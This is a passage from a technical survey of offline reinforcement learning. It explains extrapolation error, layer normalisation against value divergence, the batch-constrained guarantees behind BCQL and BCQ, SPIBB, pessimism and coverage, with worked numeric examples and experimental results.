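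The tandem results also point to a problem after training, when small errors in the values can cause the same drift into unfamiliar states that affects behaviour cloning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found related problems in methods that learn values without consulting the policy. These methods often did very well on states like those in the data, and their scores depended on how they handled new ones. How the values were turned into a policy also mattered. On one simulated cheetah task with values learned by SARSA, a policy that sought high-valued actions while staying near the data scored 131, and one that imitated the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, scored 78.

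The evidence for ranking the causes comes mostly from four of the 57 games, two of them easy. Pong, for example, has only three actions, and in many states none of them does lasting harm. The failure also depends on the algorithm. When the passive agent used QR-DQN, which predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average, it matched the active agent in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout. But in the other two games, it did worse than a passive Double DQN agent.

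Data from a single ε-greedy player are also an unusually hard case because they contain almost nothing but the preferred action, with an occasional random one. A log pooled from several human operators would probably contain more of the plausible alternatives. On a robot with continuous actions, exploration noise produces many actions close to the preferred one, from which the learner can roughly estimate how the value changes nearby. Ostrovski and colleagues did not test bootstrapping on either kind of data.

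The failure itself does extend to simulated robots and to a very different kind of learner. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, which learns a simulator of its environment, called a world model, and trains its policy inside it. Over 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, the passive agents commonly did worse than the agent that had collected the data. In a maze task, the passive agent wandered into areas that its training data hardly covered. The places on its route had a median of 37 visits in the data, compared with 650 for those on the active agent's final route.

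Chen and colleagues also gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model throughout training. The performance gap between the agents almost vanished on one hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged robot, so errors in the policy alone can cause failure. Adding about 10% of self-generated data generally restored performance, much as it had helped on Atari. These experiments confirm the tandem effect but do not establish its cause, because they did not vary the use of bootstrapping.

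### Divergence and layer normalisation

The case that bootstrapping causes divergence is stronger. The self-excitation that Yue and colleagues described cannot occur in plain regression on observed returns, because its targets are fixed.

Their remedy was to change how the network generalises. Layer normalisation rescales the n values inside a layer, for each input separately, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The squares of the rescaled values add up to n, so together they form a vector of length √n whatever the input was. A ReLU can only shorten that vector. If the output layer has weights w and adds a constant b, then

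|Q(s, a)| ≤ √n ‖w‖ + |b|

for every action, however far it lies from the data. (This leaves out the learned scaling that many versions add.) The authors of *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) cite such a limit as the reason layer normalisation reduces catastrophic overestimation. The limit can still rise during training if the weights grow.

Yue and colleagues also found that, with layer normalisation, an update had its strongest effect at the updated point and less effect farther away. The value of an unseen action at the edge of the permitted range is then less likely to rise faster than that of the recorded action that triggered the update. On data from a two-legged walker, layer normalisation kept TD3's values stable with no constraint on its actions. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways of reducing overfitting, did not keep the values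 stable.

They then added layer normalisation to existing offline algorithms. One test used Diffusion-QL, which combines value learning with imitation of the data, on a maze task for a four-legged robot. With a weak imitation term, the original algorithm learned for a while before its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong imitation term, it copied the poor data too closely to get out of the maze. Layer normalisation made training stable with the weak term. Over six maze datasets, the average score at the end of training rose from 29.6 to 80.8, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The average of each run's best score rose only from 75.4 to 87.4, so much of the benefit came from preventing scores from collapsing late in training.

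Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine walking and running datasets. Adding layer normalisation then raised the total score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unseen actions, from 50 to 300. It raised the total score of TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3, from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, it made little difference.

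These algorithms all kept their own protection against unseen actions. Layer normalisation limits how large a wrong value can become, but a wrong action can still have the highest value. So there is little reason to expect layer normalisation to prevent the tandem failures that occurred without strong overestimation.

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, carried the analysis of divergence over to the internal dynamics of Adam, the optimiser that most of these algorithms use. Near the end of training, they approximate the change in the errors with the matrix

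S = γK(X', X) − K(X, X)

where X is the set of recorded pairs and X' the pairs in their targets. K(X, X) describes how an update moves the estimates for the recorded pairs, and K(X', X) how the same update moves the targets. With small enough steps, the errors die away if every eigenvalue of S has a negative real part. Supervised learning has no K(X', X) term, so it has no feedback to amplify the errors. This fits the tandem results if divergence and bad play are separate problems: the regression test had no such feedback, and its agent still played badly.

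The same researchers compared remedies on walking and running datasets cut to 10,000 transitions. TD3+BC averaged 29.6 over nine datasets with Adam, 59.7 with layer normalisation added, and 66.1 with their own optimiser, AdamO, which keeps the network's weight matrices close to orthogonal. For implicit Q-learning (IQL), whose targets use only recorded actions, layer normalisation lowered the score on one Hopper dataset from 38.9 to 30.6 but raised it on another from 66.5 to 74.7. IQL's training error also spiked on several maze and robotic-hand tasks under Adam, so keeping unseen actions out of the targets did not guarantee stable training. *Less is More* (2026) proposes a different cause, a harmful covariance term in bootstrapped updates when coverage is weak, and reports gains of up to about 30% from controlling it.

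### Bootstrapping over long tasks

Bootstrapping can also cause failure when no actions are missing from the data. Park, Frans and colleagues demonstrated this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The dataset covered all states and actions uniformly, so overrating unseen actions could not explain the failure.

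They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose target adds up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before using an estimate. A value then passes through one sixty-fourth as many estimates on its way back from the goal. Ordinary DQN's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

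The researchers found a similar pattern on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using datasets of up to a billion transitions that they had designed for good coverage. None of the four standard offline methods they tried solved all the tasks, and scores often levelled off well below the maximum. Multi-step targets substantially improved the results on many of the tasks. The tandem study's conclusion about bootstrapping therefore applies to the failure it examined, in which the data lacked important actions, and does not rule out bootstrapping as a cause of failure in long tasks.

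With multi-step targets, an action's estimated value depends on what the behaviour policy did over the following steps, so a good action followed by mistakes looks bad. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within each short stretch of data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that learning only from fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in a simple deterministic environment with unlimited data.

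## What the batch constraint guarantees in theory

Fujimoto and colleagues proved guarantees for their constraint in problems with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can store the value of each state-action pair in a table. A table does not generalise from one pair to another, so they could calculate the effect of missing data exactly.

### The environment implied by the dataset

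Let M be the true environment and B the dataset. The proofs use a second environment, M_B, which has the same states and actions as M but gets its transition probabilities from the data:

p_B(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s, and N(s, a, s') is the number of those attempts that led to s'. If an action failed in one of its five recorded attempts, it fails with probability 1/5 in M_B. An action missing from the dataset leads to an extra state that ends the run, and the reward is the action's initial value in the learner's table.

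By Theorem 1, Q-learning on random samples from B converges to the optimal values of M_B. Sampling from B produces next states with the probabilities p_B, as acting in M_B would. An unseen state-action pair keeps its initial value, which M_B gives as a final reward for that pair. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies to M_B. With a table, offline Q-learning converges, but to the solution of M_B rather than of the original problem.

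For a given policy π, the tabular extrapolation error is the difference between its true value and its value in M_B:

ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B^π(s, a)

Writing out the Bellman equation for each term and subtracting gives a recursive formula:

ε(s, a) = Σ_{s'} [p_M(s' | s, a) − p_B(s' | s, a)] × [r(s, a, s') + γ Σ_{a'} π(a' | s') Q_B^π(s', a')] + γ Σ_{s'} p_M(s' | s, a) Σ_{a'} π(a' | s') ε(s', a')

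The first part is the error from this step. It depends on how far the recorded transition probabilities are from the true ones and how much reward follows each outcome. The rest is the discounted error from the pairs the policy visits next.

Lemma 1 gives the condition for exact evaluation. The error is zero at every pair the policy visits, whatever the reward function, if and only if p_B equals p_M at all those pairs. If the probabilities match, the first part of the formula is zero at every visited pair. Each error is then γ times an average of later errors, and because γ is less than 1, all of them must be zero. If the probabilities differ at any visited pair, some reward function produces a nonzero error. The lemma has to cover all reward functions because an estimate can also be right by luck. For example, if all rewards and initial values are zero, the estimates are correct however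 poor the data.

### Batch-constrained policies and BCQL

Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy would visit. By Theorem 2, a policy in a deterministic environment has zero extrapolation error for all reward functions if and only if it is batch-constrained. This follows from Lemma 1 because a single example of a state-action pair is enough to give it the same outcome in M_B as in M, while a missing pair leads in M_B to the extra final state, which does not exist in M.

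Some datasets allow no batch-constrained policy, because the recorded actions can lead the agent to a state with no recorded action. A dataset is coherent if every next state in it either ends the run or also appears as a state with a recorded action. The corridor log is coherent, but it would not be without the row for moving right from square 3, because a robot that reached that square would have no recorded action to take. If the dataset is coherent and contains the starting state, choosing any recorded action in each state gives a batch-constrained policy.

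Complete episodes always form a coherent dataset. A random sample of transitions might not, and an episode that a time limit cut short might not either, because the log may contain no action for its last state.

Batch-constrained Q-learning in its tabular form, BCQL, changes one thing in the Q-learning update. The maximum covers only actions that the dataset contains in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_{a' : (s', a') ∈ B} Q(s', a')]

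The agent follows the same restriction when it acts. In the corridor, BCQL would ignore the guess of 1.3 for moving left from square 3, both when computing the target for Q(2, right) and when choosing a move at square 3. The robot would therefore reach the charger.

Theorem 3 shows that, with unlimited data, BCQL converges to the optimal values Q* under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The constraint has no effect in this case, because a dataset that contains every possible transition excludes no action. One of the conditions is that the learning rate falls, but not too fast. A rate of 1/n for the nth update of a state-action pair meets this condition.

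Theorem 4 establishes that BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy in a deterministic environment if the dataset is coherent, even if the data don't cover the whole environment. This follows from the earlier results because M_B and M are identical on recorded state-action pairs, BCQL uses only those pairs, and Q-learning finds the optimal values of M_B.

The theorem guarantees that BCQL will do at least as well as any other batch-constrained policy, which implies that it will do at least as well as any complete episode in the log. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that BCQL is also guaranteed to match or outperform the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. That is slightly too strong, because a behaviour policy that acts at random may not be batch-constrained. Suppose a driver takes a valuable shortcut one time in a thousand and the log misses it. The shortcut adds to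 the driver's expected return, but BCQL cannot use it.

### Stitching two trajectories together

BCQL can also do better than every recorded episode. Take a deterministic environment and a log of two episodes, one starting in state S and one in state T, which both pass through state M:

| Episode | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | a | 0 | M |
| 1 | M | a | 1 | end |
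| 2 | T | a | 0 | M |
| 2 | M | b | 10 | end |

A third action, c, is available in M, but nobody has tried it. The learner's table happens to start with Q(M, c) = 50, and γ = 0.9.

Ordinary Q-learning picks c as the best action in M, so Q(S, a) becomes 0.9 × 50 = 45. BCQL considers only a and b in M, so Q(S, a) becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is correct. The BCQL agent goes from S to M as in episode 1 and then takes b as in episode 2, a combination that the log does not contain. Joining parts of different trajectories in this way is called stitching. The recorded return from S was only 0.9. A behaviour-cloned agent would choose between a and b at random in M, for an expected return of 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95.

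Stitching works because the value of an action in M does not depend on how the agent got there. Methods that evaluate a policy on whole episodes don't use this fact. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes one such method, importance sampling, which weights each recorded return by the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The only episode from S took action a in M, which the stitched policy never does, so its weight is zero and the estimated return is 0 instead of 9. With two equally likely actions per step, the bound on the variance of such estimates doubles with every step and reaches about a million after 20. These problems are a strong reason to keep using value functions despite the trouble bootstrapping causes.

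### One lucky outcome

Now suppose that b gives a reward of 10 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, but that its single recorded trial gave 10. The log is the same as before, so BCQL still gives b a value of 10, although the true value is 0.5. In the recursive formula, the rewarded outcome has a true probability of 0.05 and a recorded probability of 1, so the error is (0.05 − 1) × 10 = −9.5 at M and 0.9 × −9.5 = −8.55 at S.

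The agent takes b, for an expected return of 0.45 from S. Always taking a in M would have earned 0.9, and behaviour cloning 0.675. The policy satisfies the constraint because it uses only recorded state-action pairs, but it does worse than behaviour cloning.

The 5% chance of such an accident rises with the number of actions like b, because BCQL picks the action with the highest estimated value. If M offered twenty such actions and the log held one trial of each, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had paid, in which case BCQL would choose one that had. The risk also does not fall steadily as data accumulate. BCQL prefers b to a whenever more than a tenth of the trials of b have paid, and the chance of this is 5% after one trial, 37% after nine, about 8% after twenty and about 1% after a hundred.

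### What "necessary" means

Fujimoto and colleagues describe the batch constraint in the introduction to their 2019 paper as "necessary for unbiased value estimation from incomplete datasets" in finite deterministic environments. The claim rests on Theorem 2, which shows that if a policy uses even one state-action pair that is not in the dataset, its estimated value is wrong for at least one reward function, so nobody can guarantee an exact evaluation without knowing the rewards in advance.

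This claim is about evaluating policies and does not imply that policies using unseen actions perform badly. In the stitching example, the log has no data on the reward for c. The ordinary Q-learning agent's return from S is 0 if that reward is 0, and 180 if it is 200. A return of 180 is twenty times BCQL's, even though the agent's estimate of 45 is wrong.

The proof also depends on storing values in a table, with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Suppose instead that the learner knows the value of a push is proportional to its force. Recorded pushes with forces of 1 and 2 then determine the value of an untried push with force 3. Jiang and Xie give the general version for values that are linear in known features of the state and action. The data must cover every combination of features that the policy relies on, which can hold even when the policy visits pairs missing from the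 data. The resulting values are only as reliable as the assumed relationship, which the dataset cannot confirm for the missing actions.

### Falling back on the behaviour policy

BCQL treats a state-action pair seen once the same as one seen a thousand times. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed counting how often each pair was tried. In their method, SPIBB, "baseline" means the behaviour policy, and "bootstrapping" means relying on that policy where data are scarce.

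The user sets a threshold N∧. If a state-action pair appears in the dataset fewer than N∧ times, the new policy gives that action the same probability in that state as the behaviour policy did. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those tried there at least N∧ times. Suppose a longer log contains 99 trials of a in M and one lucky trial of b, and the behaviour policy takes b 1% of the time. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB keeps b at 1% and takes a otherwise. Its expected reward in M is 0.995, while BCQL's is 0.5.

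Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by no more than a margin that shrinks as N∧ grows. The guarantee holds in random environments, but proofs of this kind require very large amounts of data. A related bound in the paper covers the plain method, which computes the optimal policy for M_B. On a grid with 25 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1, that bound requires about 8 million trials of every state-action pair to limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the experiments, SPIBB worked with thresholds of 10 or 20.

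One of those experiments used such a grid, on which a move went in the requested direction 75% of the time. The researchers generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times. The plain method improved on the behaviour policy on average, but it quite often produced a disastrous one, and more data did not always help. They attributed these failures to pairs that appeared only once or twice even in large datasets, the same problem as with action b. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, more data consistently helped, and with 100 trajectories even the worst 1% of runs were acceptable.

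Unlike BCQL, SPIBB requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. When the behaviour policy was poor and highly random, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets and the plain method did better. A variant can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this lets the variant drop rare actions that look bad. The variant outperformed the original SPIBB in most tests but has no safety proof.

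Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version of SPIBB, which replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the dataset contains. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. Ordinary DQN produced policies significantly worse than the behaviour policy. The SPIBB policies were better on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more, the worst 10% of runs improved as well.

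### Rare states

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) showed that BCQL cannot be repaired just by excluding actions that the behaviour policy seldom takes, along with those that are missing, because this ignores how rare the state is. The deep version of the algorithm uses a similar rule, as does BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2019.

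Suppose a log of 10,000 transitions contains a state only once. The action recorded there makes up 100% of the recorded actions in that state, so it passes any threshold on action probability. If the outcome was lucky, the learner will steer towards that state from other states.

Liu and colleagues built two small problems of this kind, with episodes of 2 and 10 steps, and ran each method 100 times. As the dataset grew, rare events began to appear in it, and the existing methods found the best policy less often. They improved again only when the dataset was very large. SPIBB avoids this failure when it is given the behaviour policy, but it failed when it had to estimate that policy from the same scarce data.

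Their remedy is to filter on the frequency of the state and action together. Let μ̂(s, a) be the estimated share of the dataset that the pair makes up, and let b be a threshold. The target becomes

y = r + γ max_{a'} ζ(s', a') Q(s', a')

where ζ is 1 if μ̂(s', a') is at least b, and 0 otherwise. A rare pair therefore contributes a value of zero. This is a pessimistic estimate only if no return can be negative, which the paper assumes. In a task where every step costs a point, zero would be the best possible return, and the filter would attract the agent to rare states.

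For a version of the method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, they proved that the result is nearly as good as any policy that seldom leaves the well-covered pairs. If the function classes and density estimates are perfect and training runs long enough, the shortfall is at most of the order of

C V_max √(ln(|F||Π| / δ) / n) / (1 − γ)³ + V_max ε_ζ / (1 − γ)

Here n is the number of transitions, V_max the largest possible return, |F| and |Π| the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, δ the probability that the guarantee fails, and ε_ζ the discounted share of time that the comparison policy spends on filtered pairs. C is inversely proportional to the threshold b, so a low threshold allows comparison with more policies but loosens the bound. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million, so the formula is more useful for showing what the error depends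 on than for predicting its size. The bound for the Q-learning version, which is closer to BCQL, has an extra term that may not be small.

The filter also helped with neural networks. On a simulated hopping robot with 100,000 noisy transitions, the deep version of BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. Adding a filter that removed the rarest 2% of states prevented the collapse, though the test used only five random seeds. On a pole-balancing task, the method's best setting outperformed all the others, but most settings only tied with SPIBB.

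### Pessimism and partial coverage

Setting the value of rare pairs to zero is a blunt form of pessimism, which means deliberately assigning low values where the data are sparse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts pessimism with the standard strategy for online learning, which raises uncertain values so that the agent tests them. Offline, the same optimism leads the agent to choose poorly supported actions.

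*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) introduced a graded version called pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a larger penalty Γ(s, a) from value estimates that are more uncertain. For rewards between 0 and 10, a reasonable penalty for the average of n trials is about 12/√n. The longer log has 99 trials of a and one of b, so a scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, b scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent takes a.

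Whether that is the right decision depends on the environment:

| Method | Action in M | Average reward if b pays 10 one time in twenty | Average reward if b always pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQL | always b | 0.5 | 10 |
| SPIBB | a 99%, b 1% | 0.995 | 1.09 |
| Frequency filter or penalty | always a | 1 | 1 |

BCQL's reliance on a single trial is justified if the environment is deterministic. The other methods protect against lucky outcomes, but they also exclude good actions that have too little evidence behind them.

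Later theory also measures how well the dataset covers a policy, instead of only checking whether it contains a given state-action pair. Jiang and Xie define the coverage coefficient C_π as the largest ratio, over all pairs, between the share of time the policy spends on a pair and that pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, C_π is at least 10. If the policy uses a pair with no data, C_π is infinite. For a finite dataset, a batch-constrained policy is therefore one with a finite C_π. Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated return grows with √(C_π/n), where n is the dataset size, so a policy with ten times the coefficient needs ten times the data for the same bound.

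Older guarantees required the data to cover every possible policy well. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy well, because the penalty keeps poorly covered alternatives from looking better than they are. *A Tutorial* (2025) explains that the learner then aims only to do about as well as the covered policy, rather than to approximate the best possible one.

Coverage is not sufficient when values aren't stored in a table. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result that fitted Q-iteration can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter linear function that can represent the correct values exactly. Their bound also assumes Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function the learner can represent gives another function it can represent. A table always meets this condition, but a neural network may not. A larger network doesn't necessarily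 come closer to meeting it, because it can represent more functions and must also be able to represent their updates.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that even these conditions together can be too weak. In their example, the agent first chooses between actions u and v. One yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ for some small Δ. The better action leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a state where the best action is in the data. The worse one leads to a state where the reward of 1 comes from either action x or action y, and the data contain neither.

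The data cover the optimal policy well, with a coefficient of at most 2, and the learner is given four candidate value functions, one of which is the true one. But the optimal values of u and v differ only by Δ, and a learner that picks the wrong one has to guess between x and y. A learner can identify the better action by comparing the payoffs of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. It can also try to trace where each action leads, but this takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of states. No algorithm can avoid both sample requirements under these assumptions alone.

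Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore separate the difficulty of estimating the value function from that of finding one policy that does well under every value function still consistent with the data. The second problem becomes manageable when there is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or when the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. With such a penalty, they reduced the amount of data sufficient for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 10,000 to 100. They also gave the first analysis of conservative Q-learning that goes beyond the tabular setting.

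## The BCQ algorithm for continuous actions

BCQL lets the agent take an action only if the dataset records that action in the current state. On a robot with continuous joint angles, the same state hardly ever occurs twice, so most recorded states have only one recorded action, and nearly every state the robot will meet is missing from the data. The agent would therefore usually have no actions to choose from. BCQ, the deep-learning version, replaces the look-up with a learned model that generates actions like those recorded in similar states. The agent samples a few actions from this model and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

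Fujimoto and colleagues build BCQ from four networks. A generative model G proposes actions, a perturbation network ξ adjusts each proposal slightly, and two Q-networks, Q₁ and Q₂, score the results. All four learn from the same fixed dataset, and each training step updates every network once.

### Modelling the recorded actions

Each training step draws 100 transitions (s, a, r, s') at random from the dataset and uses them to train G first.

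G has to be able to produce different actions for the same situation, which an ordinary network trained to predict the recorded action can't do. Suppose half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle (−1) and half steered right (+1). The network would minimize its squared error by predicting 0, which no driver chose and which hits the obstacle, whereas G has to produce sometimes −1 and sometimes +1.

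BCQ uses a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder takes the state and the recorded action, and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of a short vector z, the latent vector. The training procedure draws z from the corresponding normal distributions, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the action from the state and z. The loss is

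(a − ã)² + w × ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j²)

where ã is the reconstructed action. The first term is the reconstruction error. The sum, together with its factor of ½, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with a standard normal distribution, and it is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The latent vector has J components, twice as many as the action, and the weight w is 1/(2J). For the Hopper, which has three joints, J is 6 and w is 1/12.

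The KL term lets BCQ generate actions without the encoder. If the encoder's vectors roughly follow a standard normal distribution, the decoder can turn random samples from that distribution into plausible actions. At the obstacle, some samples would give −1 and others +1.

When generating actions, BCQ clips each component of z to between −0.5 and 0.5 to limit generalisation beyond the recorded actions. This is a strong restriction, since about 62% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside that range. Clipping probably makes unusual recorded actions harder to generate if the encoder places them far from zero.

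### Computing the target

BCQ next samples n = 10 actions from G for the next state s'. The perturbation network adds a number between −Φ and Φ to each component of each action. Without these adjustments, the agent would need many more samples to find an action slightly better than the ones it drew.

Fujimoto and colleagues do not state the value of Φ for their main experiments. DI-engine, an open-source library with its own implementation of BCQ, uses 0.05 by default. For a joint whose commands run from −1 to 1, this allows a shift of at most 2.5% of the range in either direction.

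The target for the Q-networks is

y = r + γ max_i [λ min_j Q'_j(s', a_i) + (1 − λ) max_j Q'_j(s', a_i)]

where a_i is the ith perturbed candidate, j is 1 or 2, and the primes mark target copies, as in DDPG. The settings are γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.75, so the lower of the two scores gets three quarters of the weight. With two candidates, the calculation could look like this:

| Candidate | Score from Q'₁ | Score from Q'₂ | Mean | Weighted value |
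|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.25 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 |

BCQ selects candidate A, although B has the higher mean. If the reward is 1, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.25, or about 6.2.

The weighted value equals the mean of the two scores minus (λ − ½) times the gap between them. With λ = 0.75, a candidate's value is the mean minus a quarter of the gap. Setting λ to 1 gives the minimum, which TD3 uses, and setting it to 0.5 gives the mean. In this example, A is chosen for any λ above 0.6.

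Fujimoto and colleagues intended the weighting as a penalty on unfamiliar states, where two networks that were initialized differently are more likely to disagree. An action that leads to such a state gets a lower target, which pushes the policy towards states the dataset contains. The penalty fails if both networks make the same mistake, which is a real possibility because they train on the same data and targets.

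Fujimoto et al. considered TD3's full minimum over two Q-networks unnecessary because choosing among a few constrained candidates causes less overestimation than maximising over all actions. The target still overestimates somewhat because it takes the maximum of ten noisy value estimates.

### Updating the networks and acting

A gradient step then updates both Q-networks to reduce (y − Q_j(s, a))² for the recorded state and action. If the transition ended the episode, the target y is just the reward r. Reaching the time limit doesn't count as ending the episode, so the target for that last transition still includes the estimated value of the next state.

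BCQ next updates the perturbation network ξ. For each state s in the sample, it generates one action a and adjusts ξ to increase Q₁(s, a + ξ(s, a, Φ)). DDPG updates its actor the same way, except that in BCQ the perturbed action must stay within Φ of the generated action. Finally, BCQ moves the target copies of ξ and the two Q-networks 0.5% of the way towards the current versions.

BCQ has no network that outputs the agent's action directly. To act in state s, the agent generates ten actions, perturbs them and takes the one that Q₁ scores highest:

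π(s) = a_k + ξ(s, a_k, Φ), where k = argmax_i Q₁(s, a_i + ξ(s, a_i, Φ)) and a_1, …, a_n come from G(s)

The penalty for disagreement does not affect this choice. An agent acting on the scores in the table would take B, because the first network gives it 9, even though the target used the value of A. The candidates are sampled randomly, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. Tianshou, another open-source library, by default draws 10 candidates for the target and 100 for acting, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues drew 10 for both.

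### Between cloning and Q-learning

The settings n and Φ determine where BCQ falls between behaviour cloning and Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the agent takes whatever action G generates, which is behaviour cloning. If n is unlimited and Φ covers the whole range of actions, the agent maximises its value estimate over all possible actions, as in Q-learning.

If all the actions G might generate in a state are ranked by estimated value, the best of 10 samples lies on average at the 91st percentile, and the best of 100 at the 99th. A larger n therefore makes the agent greedier. But the agent can only choose an action it has drawn, so without perturbation, no action can become more than n times as likely as it was under G. For example, if G produces an action once in a thousand samples, an agent with n = 10 will take it at most once in a hundred decisions, however much the Q-network overestimates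 its value.

Perturbation has a different effect. Like DDPG's actor, ξ climbs the Q-network's mistakes too, and only Φ limits the damage.

The constraint also depends on G, a neural network that can generate actions unlike any in the data. If 1% of its samples are such actions, a set of 10 samples contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 about 63% of the time. The agent will choose the unseen action if its estimated value is the highest in the set. Drawing more samples therefore makes the agent more likely to find a good rare action, but also more likely to pick one of the generative model's mistakes.

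BCQ can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states. Fujimoto and colleagues list three aims for a batch-constrained policy: to choose actions close to those in the data, to reach states where the data are familiar, and to obtain a high value. They rank the first aim highest because the other two can't be estimated properly without it. BCQ addresses the second only through the gap between its two Q-networks. It can make an action at most n times as likely as under G, but this limit applies to each decision separately, so over an episode of H steps a sequence of actions can become up to n^H times as likely. The agent can therefore end up in states that are very rare in the dataset, where G also has little data to learn from. Liu and colleagues use this weakness in their examples with rare states.

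### Tests on four datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the same three simulated robots and the same three datasets on which DDPG had failed: the final buffer, the concurrent buffer and the expert's imitation data. They added a fourth dataset, imperfect demonstrations, with 100,000 transitions from an expert whose actions were random on 30% of steps and had Gaussian noise of 0.3 added on the rest.

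The other methods were DDPG, DQN and two forms of behaviour cloning. One form used an ordinary network trained on squared error. The other used only BCQ's generative model, so comparing it with full BCQ shows what the value estimates and perturbations contribute.

BCQ was the only method that matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on every dataset, using the same settings for all of them. It also outperformed every other method except on the imitation data, where behaviour cloning did best. BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN.

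The methods differed most on the imperfect demonstrations. Cloning and ordinary deep reinforcement learning both did badly, while BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. A rough calculation suggests why cloning had trouble. If the random actions average zero, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.7 times the expert's action, so the cloned robot pushes too weakly with every joint. A generative model that reproduced the mixture faithfully would output a random action 30% of the time. But the chance that ten samples are all random is about six in a million, so BCQ's Q-networks nearly always have an expert-like action to choose.

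The baseline for BCQ was the average return of the episodes in the dataset. Added noise had lowered that return, and BCQ ran without the noise, so outperforming the noisy demonstrator does not mean that BCQ matched the original expert. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint, because BCQ has a second Q-network and DDPG does not. The experiments did not include TD3, which has two Q-networks but no constraint.

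An experiment that varies only the constraint, Φ, gives more direct evidence. On the imitation data, BCQ's returns dropped clearly as Φ increased, and its value estimates became less stable, as expected if values are less reliable for actions farther from the data. However, departing from an expert's recorded actions offers little gain, so the experiment can't show which Φ would be best for a mixed or mediocre dataset.

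Fujimoto and colleagues also tried to do without the generative model. They trained ensembles of 4 and 10 Q-networks on expert data from the Hopper task, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If disagreement were a perfect measure of uncertainty, this policy would have imitated the expert. The value estimates were stable, but neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both did worse than BCQ. The larger ensemble measured uncertainty better, and a still larger one might have worked, but it would have required more computation. This failure gives some reason to doubt BCQ's own penalty, which relies on disagreement between only two networks.

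BCQ was less robust on HalfCheetah. The published settings never failed, but with slight changes, the value estimates occasionally became unstable on the concurrent dataset for some random seeds after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model was producing actions unlike those in the data, and suggested training it for longer or using a better one. The agent still performed well in these cases, which they credited to the part of the algorithm that resembles behavioral cloning. Overestimation can inflate every candidate's value without making the agent choose a bad action, provided most of the candidates are good.

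### Replacing the autoencoder

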